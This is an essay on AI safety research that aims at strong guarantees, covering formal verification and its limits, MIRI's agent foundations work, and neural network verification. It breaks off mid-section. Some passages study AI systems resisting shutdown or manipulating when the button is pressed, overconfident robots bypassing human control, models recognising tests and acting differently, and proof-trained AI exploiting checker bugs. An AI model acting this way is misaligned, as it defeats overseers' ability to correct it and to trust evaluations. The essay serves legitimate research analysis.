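# AI safety research that aimed at strong guarantees: what it delivered along the way and how funders should value it

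## What counts as a strong guarantee, and what can be worth having without one

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of its evidence comes from testing, in which researchers give a model many tasks, look for bad behaviour and try to train it away. A smaller body of work has aimed to prove that a system will be safe, or to put a firm upper limit on the chance that it won't be. Nobody has yet done either for a frontier system, one of the most capable AI models of its day. But the people who tried have produced other things, and funders have to decide what those are worth.

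A small example shows the difference between testing and proof. Suppose two companies sell controllers for the traffic lights at a crossing. One company has run its controller through a million simulated light changes and has never seen green in both directions. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. So the buyer learns that the controller probably fails fewer than three times in a million changes, provided that real traffic resembles the simulation. At 3,000 changes a day, that could still mean green in both directions about once every four months.

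The other company has proved that its controller never shows green in both directions. Both lights are red when the controller starts, and the program turns a light green only while the other is red. No single change can therefore lead from a safe state to a double green, so no sequence of changes can either, including sequences nobody thought of in advance.

This difference cost the chipmaker Intel about $475 million in 1994. A table that its Pentium processor used for division was missing five entries, and by one estimate the chip gave wrong answers for about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. A million random test divisions would have had roughly one chance in nine thousand of hitting the fault. Harrison's *Floating-point verification* gives the loss as a reason for Intel's particular interest in proving its arithmetic correct.

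### What a guarantee is relative to

A *specification* is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For the crossing, it is that the two lights are never green at once. *Formal verification* means proving, by reasoning that a machine can check, that a system satisfies its specification. The proof is a *certificate*, which is an object that is hard to find but easy to check and that, if valid, shows that the specification holds. Similarly, the factors of a huge number may take years to find but can be checked almost instantly by multiplying them.

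Certificates are attractive for AI because nobody has to trust whatever finds them. An opaque model can search for the proof, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper sets out a framework built from a world model, a specification and a verifier.

A *strong guarantee* is a proof, or a bound with stated assumptions, showing that a system meets a safety requirement in all covered cases, not only the tested ones. Every such guarantee depends on a specification, a model of the system's surroundings and a checker, and all three have gone wrong in practice.

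The simplest failures are in the specification. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives a small example of a function that is meant to add one to a number but subtracts one instead. The function is still provably correct, because its specification only requires it to turn whole numbers into whole numbers. Specifications like this are also written by accident. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits a benchmark of programming exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and lists 80 faulty reference specifications. In some, missing brackets left a condition that any program would satisfy. In another, a program that always returns −1 would pass. These were short exercises about things like string lengths, and a requirement such as "do not harm people" will be harder to specify.

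A guarantee can also fail because of something outside the system that was proved correct. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and its developers have proved that its code matches its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions: that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level processor code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are right, and that attached devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The secrecy proof also does not cover information leaked through timing. The developers conclude that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", but they reasonably think that a short list of assumptions is much better than having to trust thousands of lines of code.

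An AI system that acts among people has no such short list. It needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how its actions affect its surroundings, and that model will contain errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how these errors weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe within the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, even a flawless proof guarantees a 99.9% chance of staying safe over a thousand steps but only a 37% chance over a million.

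The proof checker can also have bugs. Lean has a *kernel*, a small program that accepts or rejects every proof. In July 2026, according to an account skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, a malicious program could have used the same bug to pass off a proof of any statement. An independent checker did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. According to Computer Things, checker bugs are far rarer than wrong specifications or wrong assumptions, and that seems right for honest authors. It may be less true for an AI system trained heavily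 to get its proofs accepted, because such training also rewards finding bugs in the checker.

People who dispute a machine-checked proof often confuse these questions. The Lean archive for the Riemann Hypothesis, a central problem about prime numbers, contains 175,187 machine-written files and came without a paper. A critic found that one definition in it, supposed to express a geometric condition, was just "True", and concluded that the archive proved nothing. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) rebuilds the whole archive and rebuts this. An empty definition ruins a proof if the final statement depends on it, because the statement then means less than it seems to. If the definition appears only in the middle of the proof, it cannot let a false conclusion through, since the kernel checks every step.

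*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which an AI agent attacked a file-compression program that other AI agents had written and proved correct. In 105 million runs on random and malformed inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two faults outside what the proofs covered: a crash in the part that reads archives, which had no specification, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software whose correctness every Lean proof assumes.

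### Four strengths of guarantee

Researchers use the word "guarantee" for results of very different strength.

| Strength | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for all inputs | For every file under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original | Whether the specification, the world model and the checker are right |
| Probabilistic bound | The chance of a dangerous failure in any hour is below one in a billion | All of that, plus the failures that the bound permits |
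| Asymptotic result, which holds only in a limit | A search that ran forever would eventually try every input | How much the search has covered by any given date |
| Result for an idealised agent | A perfectly rational assistant that is unsure what its user wants will heed the user's feedback | Whether any real system is close enough to the ideal |

Dalrymple and colleagues count asymptotic results as a kind of guarantee, but in their ranking of verifiers, a method that covers every input in the limit doesn't provide a strong guarantee unless it comes with a formula for how much it has covered after a finite time. That seems the right place to draw the line, because developers can test a system for only a finite time before deploying it.

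The assistant in the table comes from *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a mathematical game in which a human and a machine share one goal but only the human knows what it is. When both play optimally, the machine learns actively and the human teaches. We can't apply this result to a trained neural network until someone shows that both the network and the human play nearly optimally. By the definition above, only the proof and the probabilistic bound are strong guarantees. Much of the best-known theory in AI safety consists of asymptotic and idealised results, so its value has to come from something other than strong guarantees.

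*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

### Why some researchers thought testing could not be enough

Part of the argument is about rare failures and predates modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers flight software that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission, or about once in ten billion hours. One test system would need about 1.14 million years to produce a single failure, and 10,000 systems running in parallel would need 114 years. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help either. For one experimental program, their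 model gave an expected wait of 340,000 years for the last bug that had to be removed to appear.

The testing time required is less of an obstacle for AI. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system, but a developer can run a million copies of a language model, which cuts ten billion hours of testing to a little over a year. Someone or something would still have to judge whether each answer was acceptable.

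Tests also have to resemble real use, which is the harder problem. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without anyone having to intervene. If other drivers later learn that they can drive aggressively around it, its record no longer applies. Deliberate attackers are worse because they search for inputs that testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

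A very capable system might also break the resemblance itself, by recognising a test and behaving better in it. Models can already recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model did best. Models do not always say when they suspect a test, as Anthropic reported of its Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

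It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others, yet the researchers saw no systematic influence on outcomes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed such suspicions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave when tempted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found little effect. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

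The effect may well be modest so far, but that is little reassurance to anyone who wants a guarantee. The 3/n rule holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and more tests of the same kind cannot establish that it does.

Developers mostly take the opposing view, that many layers of imperfect evidence are enough. Evaluations supply most of the evidence in the industry's *safety cases*, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This approach is reasonable. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous act in a thousand, and their misses are independent, one in a billion gets past all three. No proof is available for these systems anyway, and even a proof has assumptions that only observation can support.

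The weak point of layering is the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify this assumption at such low failure rates, even for programs that separate teams wrote. If one dangerous act in ten thousand would defeat all three safeguards, the combined miss rate is about one in ten thousand, and adding safeguards with the same blind spot will not improve it. Models' ability to recognise tests is a plausible blind spot for every safeguard that relies on watching behaviour. Defenders of layering can answer that some safeguards look inside the model instead, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far to trust those safeguards.

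Layered evidence also tends to produce a judgement rather than a number. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour to "low rather than very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty, as its August 2026 risk report discusses. Revising the assessment in response to new evidence was appropriate, but a judgement of "low" falls far short of showing that the risk is one in a billion.

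### What can be worth having anyway

*Interim value* is whatever an agenda produces that is useful even if the agenda never reaches its final goal. It can be a theorem that others build on, a concept that lets people pose a question they could not pose clearly before, a tool such as software or a dataset that outsiders can use, or trained people who take their skills to other work. It can also be an informative failure, which is a negative result specific enough to change what others try. A project that merely runs out of money doesn't qualify, because nobody learns from its failure. Butler and Finelli's paper is an example of an informative failure because it gives reasons why a whole approach cannot work.

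Proof work quite often produces by-products like this. While checking the mathematics behind Intel's division algorithms, Harrison noticed that a key published theorem assumed more than it needed to, and that the weaker assumption allowed faster algorithms. Although nobody had commissioned the proofs to improve speed, Harrison's *Formal verification of IA-64 division algorithms* credits them with "significant efficiency improvements".

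Almost any project can be given a flattering list of by-products, so funders should ask who used each one, for what, and whether it would have appeared anyway. Harrison's algorithms were used for everyday arithmetic, and Intel recommended his division routines to people who write compilers and mathematical libraries. But similar work would probably have appeared anyway. A flaw in the Pentium's division had cost Intel $475 million, which gave it reason to pay for such work, and teams at AMD and IBM were proving similar things, so a charity that had funded Harrison's work could have claimed little of the credit.

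The last test is the *counterfactual share*, the part of a result's value that would not have arisen, or not as soon, without the funding. If another group would have built the same tool two years later, the funder bought two years of its use. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so estimates rest on clues, such as whether anyone else was working on the problem and how long the idea had gone unpursued.

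A research programme can also have *option value*, the extra worth of being able to continue, expand or stop a project after learning more. It can have this value before it has produced anything. For example, a farmer who does not know whether a field will grow vines can plant one row first. The grapes from that row may never be worth the work, but if the vines thrive she can plant the whole field, and if they die she has lost only a row.

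The option value of planting one row first disappears if the grower would plant the whole field whatever happened to the row, or if she would have to decide before the row showed anything. Option value is also easy to count twice. If the vines die and her neighbours decide not to plant, they have gained from an informative failure, which is interim value. Her own saving from not planting the rest is already included in the option value.

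## Agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. At first it aimed to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He came to think this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on how to make such a machine safe. In 2013 it turned mainly to *agent foundations*, research that seeks mathematical accounts of how an ideal or reliable agent reasons, decides and accepts correction.

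In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that even extensive testing would not justify trusting a system smarter than its designers. They cited an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, given the task of designing an oscillator, used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have predicted this from a simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant.

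Soares and Fallenstein wanted developers to understand why a system would behave well, and they illustrated this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end. No computer can search the whole tree, but knowing about this ideal player lets people explain what a practical chess program is approximating and why its shortcuts should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general reasoning.

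This is a more modest goal than proving that a particular AI is safe. Soares, who later ran MIRI, has said that the institute did not expect anyone to write code that is literally proven safe. The agenda left out program verification because many people were already studying it, and favoured problems that other AI researchers were unlikely to solve in their normal work. If somebody finds a use for a result, that choice should raise the share of its value that would not have existed without MIRI's work.

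The main problems were how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, how it should choose between actions, how it could trust a successor more capable than itself, and how to build an agent that lets people correct it.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory works well for uncertainty about a coin toss but badly for uncertainty about a calculation. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact then follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under probability theory, a reasoner must be at least as sure of a conclusion as of whatever implies it. So a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

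*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) replaced this impossible standard with one based on a stock market. Every sentence in a formal language has a share, which pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner sets a price for each share every day. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a 75% chance of being true.

Meanwhile, a separate, slow process proves theorems. On day n, for example, it might release every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is for the prices to be sensible well before the proofs arrive.

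The traders in this market are computer programs that use past and present prices to choose what to buy and sell. The only traders that count are those whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the day number. Their orders must also change smoothly as prices change. This requirement matters for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents the sentence is true and worth a dollar, and at 50 cents it is false and worth nothing. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at any price. If the trader has to switch gradually, there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there.

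A trader *exploits* the market if its potential losses are limited but its potential gains are unlimited. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it then gains 50 cents a day forever.

A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trading program can exploit. This requirement, the *logical induction criterion*, relaxes the standard used in an old argument for probability theory, which holds that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That standard makes anyone who has overlooked a single logical fact irrational, since a bookmaker who knows the fact can profit from the oversight. The logical induction criterion allows oversights as long as no efficient program can make unlimited profits from them.

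Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, adding one more each day. It gives each trader a budget that limits its losses, then combines their orders into those of one big trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the big trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The permitted gain halves each day, so the total never exceeds a dollar. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the big trader could too, so this limit means that none of them can.

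The criterion implies that the price of each sentence must converge. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time by buying at the low price and selling at the high one. In the limit, every provable sentence costs a dollar, every refutable one costs nothing, and the prices of the rest obey the laws of probability.

Logical inductors also learn patterns faster than anyone can prove them. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists and each new input takes far longer to run. After enough examples, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that the output for input n will be 0, 1 or 2, even if computing it would take another million years. The paper compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved claims after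 checking enough of the earlier ones.

The digits of π show what happens when there is no pattern to learn. Consider the sentences "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that nobody could write out A(4) in full. The theorem-proving process will take an extremely long time to reach these digits, and there is no known shortcut. If the reasoner kept pricing such sentences at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share in each. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader would take in $15 and pay out about $10 for every hundred shares. It would have to limit its unsettled bets to cap its possible losses, and each bet might take longer than the age of the universe to settle, but the criterion sets no deadline. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a different trader would profit by buying. The price of each new sentence must therefore approach 10 cents and stay there until the reasoner can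 work out the digit.

The lack of a deadline also makes the algorithm impractical. It eventually behaves well, but there can be no general formula for when. If we could compute, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price would stay above any level we chose, we could use the prices to determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no computer program can do. The algorithm also wastes computing power and has no way to select the questions worth working on. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

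By the standards set out earlier, logical induction is an asymptotic result about an idealised reasoner, and it guarantees nothing about any AI system in use. Its value is mostly as a definition. The paper lists 17 properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner, some of which earlier work had shown to be incompatible. The algorithm has the first 12, and 10 of those follow from the other two, which are that the method is computable and that nobody can exploit it. Researchers had not previously known how many of the properties they could have at once. They can now also check whether another method of reasoning meets the logical induction criterion.

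### Trusting a successor

An AI that builds a more capable successor cannot predict everything the successor will do, because a successor it could fully predict would not be more capable. It therefore needs some general reason to trust the successor. Soares and Fallenstein studied the simplest case, in which both agents act only on proofs.

Suppose the successor will do something only after proving that it is safe, and the parent uses the same proof system. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the parent must prove that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, prevents this, because a system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. So the parent can trust the successor's proof that an action is safe only if the parent's own system can already prove that the action is safe. The parent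 would have to examine every action itself, which it was trying to avoid.

The parent could use a stronger system that can prove the successor's system reliable. But the successor would then have to give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

MIRI found partial ways around this obstacle. One paper summarised in MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* adds the missing step to the HOL4 proof assistant by assuming that a certain extremely large infinite set exists, which standard mathematics cannot prove. Logical inductors, another partial solution, learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. They avoid the paradoxes because this trust is probabilistic and because traders respond smoothly to prices.

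Löb's theorem also had a constructive use. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. In 2014 Bárász and colleagues studied programs that can read each other's code before playing. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. They can prove that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, they will both find it and cooperate, and by Löb's theorem this is enough to make mutual cooperation provable. A program that always betrays can't exploit them, because they can't prove that it will cooperate. A later paper, which MIRI's *Research* page still featured in November 2026, extended the result to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

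Today's AI systems do not act on proofs, so the obstacle in its original form does not affect them. Soares and Fallenstein expected this objection and pointed out that similar difficulties had appeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic. That is some evidence that the problem extends beyond formal proof, but logical induction suggests that using probabilities can reduce it considerably.

### The shutdown button

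An AI is *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if it is switched off or given a different one. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, studied a simple case of the problem, in which the agent has a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should not stop people from pressing it or trick them into pressing it. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Until the button is pressed, the agent should do its normal job.

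The obvious way to score an agent can reward it for interfering with the use of its shutdown button. The agent gets one score, U_N, for its normal work if nobody presses the button and another, U_S, for shutting down safely if somebody does. If normal work is worth 100 points and shutting down is worth 10, the agent gains 90 points by disconnecting the button. If shutting down is worth 200 points instead, the agent gains 100 by pressing the button itself or alarming somebody into pressing it.

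Armstrong had proposed making the two outcomes equally attractive. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a compensation:

θ = E[U_N | button not pressed] − E[U_S | button pressed]

Here E[…] stands for the expected score. In the example, the compensation is 90 points, so the agent expects 100 points either way and seems to have no reason to interfere.

Even with the compensation included, the agent has an incentive to influence when people press the button. Its expected score always equals E[U_N | button not pressed], and it can raise this figure by changing the circumstances in which the button is pressed. Suppose its project has an even chance of being worth 100 points or nothing, so that its expected score is 50. If it arranges for its operators to press the button whenever the project fails, the project has succeeded in every case where nobody presses the button.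 The expected score rises to 100, so the agent has an incentive to get itself shut down half the time.

The natural fix is to base the compensation on what would have happened if nobody had been able to press the button. This removes the incentive to time the shutdown, but the agent now plans as though nobody will ever press the button. If the wire to the button comes loose and repairing it would take one point's worth of work, the agent will leave it loose. It also will not go to any trouble to make new agents obey the button.

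The paper ended without a solution, leaving the problem "wide-open", in the words of its abstract. The failure was informative because the paper set out what a solution must do and showed which requirement each proposal broke, so anyone with a new idea could check it against those requirements.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, soon tried a different approach. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies a robot that wants whatever its human user wants but is not sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

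Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and the human allows the plan only when it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot leaves the off switch alone because the human knows whether the plan is good and will block it if it is bad.

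The argument is weaker if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice one time in ten. The uncertain robot still does better by waiting, which is now worth 5. But a robot that is 99% sure its plan is good expects 9.8 from acting and only 8.9 from waiting, so it bypasses her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance this requires, since a robot that is too sure of itself will ignore an unreliable human and one that is too unsure will keep deferring and be of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human first sends the robot information about her preferences. The robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but otherwise it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

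Soares and Fallenstein had objected to this kind of solution two years before the game appeared. An agent uncertain about values will accept new information about them but still resist changes to its *method* of learning about values, which might be faulty. A robot with a bad enough method could become 99% sure of something false, and by the calculation above, it would then go ahead. This seems to me the main weakness of the off-switch result as a safety argument, because the robot defers as long as its uncertainty is well founded, but people most need an off switch when its reasoning has gone wrong.

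### Two concepts without finished theories

*Functional decision theory* grew out of cases in which others can predict or copy an agent. Suppose an AI plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, it should betray the copy, because neither one's choice can physically affect the other's. But both will make the same choice, so if they reason this way, both betray and do worse than if both had cooperated. Under functional decision theory, the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results everywhere the function runs, so it cooperates. Applying this in general requires knowing what would follow if a function gave an output that it does not in fact give, and nobody has a satisfactory account of that. Soares and Fallenstein asked, for instance, what the first player should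 conclude if its opponent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

In 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI gave the name *embedded agency* to a group of problems that arise because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. The best-known theories of ideal agents leave this out. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the agent sits outside the world and receives one bit of data at a time. A real AI runs on hardware that it could damage or modify, and it is too small to contain a complete model of a world that includes itself. Its goals may also stop making sense as it learns more. Suppose we tell it to produce diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms, and it then adopts a new theory of physics that describes the world in other terms. It needs some way to find the atoms in that theory. Demski and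 Garrabrant collect such questions and explain how they are related, but do not answer them.

### Who used the work

It is easy to overestimate the influence of this research, because many people have picked up its vocabulary without using its results.

Logical induction has had some documented use, mainly in further theory. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* builds on the original paper's notation and its system of budgeted traders. A later theory of bounded rationality applies a similar idea to decisions, and requires an agent to keep testing every hypothesis it can compute efficiently. The work also reached academic computer science. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at a conference on rationality and knowledge. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described the original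 paper on his blog, in *Stuff That's Happened*. His post shows that experts outside MIRI paid attention to the work, but not that they used it. I don't expect to find a logical inductor in any product, because the algorithm is so impractical.

Philosophers have taken up the other two strands. Ben Levinstein and Soares defended functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Elliott Thornley later proved three theorems about the shutdown problem in *Philosophical Studies*. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so. Thornley built on the 2015 paper, starting from much the same requirements and making the difficulty more precise.

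The off-switch game is a less clear case. It deals with the same problem, but its solution relies on the robot's uncertainty about human wishes and does not use compensation. At most, MIRI can claim to have helped draw attention to the problem. The connection to AI developers is looser still. They now also describe the behaviour they want from their models as "corrigible", but they try to produce it by training on examples and written principles, which does not depend on the mathematics of 2015. The word may still have been useful to them as a short name for that behaviour.

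Without MIRI, logical induction would probably have taken a long time to appear. The statistician I. J. Good had described the problem by 1950, and philosophers had proposed several of the desired properties by 1967. Nearly fifty years later, nobody had derived them from a single criterion, and few people were trying. By contrast, someone else would probably have posed the corrigibility problem fairly soon, though perhaps not with the same list of requirements. The Berkeley group was studying off switches within two years of MIRI's work, and the worry that a machine might resist being switched off was already familiar.

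So the counterfactual share seems to be highest for the result with the fewest practical uses. This is unsurprising for an agenda that deliberately looked for neglected problems, because others tend to neglect a problem when they cannot see a use for the answer.

### The end of the programme and what came after

From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into a more engineering-heavy line of alignment research, while agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. At the end of 2020 Soares judged that the newer line had largely failed. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

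MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of that month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team from the start, but as AI advanced, they grew increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

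MIRI's reason was that too little time was available; it did not claim that the research had reached a dead end. When it polled its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away. Anyone who expects AI to develop more slowly, or research to go faster, could accept MIRI's assessment of the quality of the work and still want to fund it.

Some readers of the newsletter made similar arguments. One had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that AI systems might soon be able to help with such research and that the field should be ready to use them. After talking to the team, this reader concluded that the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in its work. Another reader said that a halt to AI development is useful only if people use the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not keep supporting research that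 it thought humanity would need. A MIRI employee answered that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee personally thought it was good that the research existed.

The second reader's question is hard to answer if one accepts MIRI's own strategy. If the plan is a halt, time is no longer so short, and the main reason for closing the team is much weaker. MIRI could reply that it can't do everything and that the halt has to come first. That is a fair reason for one organisation to specialise, but it doesn't give other funders a reason to avoid this work.

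The team did not become a new institute straight away. In June 2024 its members had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, and the most likely plan was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers. That August, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet found funding. He had already lost research time to the closure, having spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to it and then on applications.

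Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, leads related work elsewhere on *infra-Bayesianism*, which addresses one of the problems of embedded agency. An ordinary Bayesian learner can go badly wrong if none of its hypotheses is true, and an agent smaller than its world can hardly have a hypothesis that describes all of it. An infra-Bayesian agent uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world, each allowing a range of probabilities, and plans for the worst case within that range. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit that had housed this research, reported that the research was becoming a separate project and that trainees from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, had contributed to it. In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy published limits on how much an agent of this general kind can lose while it is learning. These limits hold after a finite number of steps, so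 in this respect they are closer to a strong guarantee than logical induction is.

MIRI itself still does a little alignment research. In November 2026, its *Research* page described this work as "a fairly small part of our activities". Two of the three alignment papers it featured were *Corrigibility* and *Logical Induction*, which were then 11 and 10 years old.

The case for keeping the field ready for AI assistance has become stronger since 2024, because AI systems can now prove open conjectures. But relying on AI assistance fits poorly with the original agenda. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they thought it would be unsafe to delegate them to machines. For example, an AI with a reason to deceive its designers would be a poor choice for designing a shutdown button.

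Proof checkers can catch errors in AI-written proofs, but they do not help with choosing the definitions. Every version of the compensation for the shutdown button did what its formula required, and a machine could have verified this. But someone still had to notice that an agent built that way would not fix a loose wire to its own off switch. Much of agent foundations is work like this, and AI-written proofs will help with it only if there are still people who know what the definitions are for.

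## Proofs about neural networks

Unlike agent foundations, which is about ideal agents, neural network verification deals with trained networks. Researchers try to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some region, such as every position of an approaching aircraft within a certain distance, or every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. Such a proof is a strong guarantee in the full sense, and the best tools now produce thousands of them. But the networks are small, and proving that the output stays within the limits usually falls far short of proving that the system is safe.

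### A network with two neurons

A neural network is a long formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers learned in training, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A very common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Here is a network with one input, x, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is *interval arithmetic*, which carries a range through the formula instead of a single number. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because interval arithmetic doesn't take into account that both neurons depend on the same x and so can't both reach their maximum at once.

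We can fix this by splitting the problem by the sign of x. If x is zero or more, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, so y = −x. In both cases, y is at most 1.

Each neuron whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases, so n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Researchers therefore look for methods that are fast on the networks people care about, and each method gives something up.

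### Exact solvers, bounds and votes

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, looks for a counterexample. In the example above, it would search for an x between −1 and 1 that makes y at least 1.5. If it shows that no such x exists, it has proved the claim.

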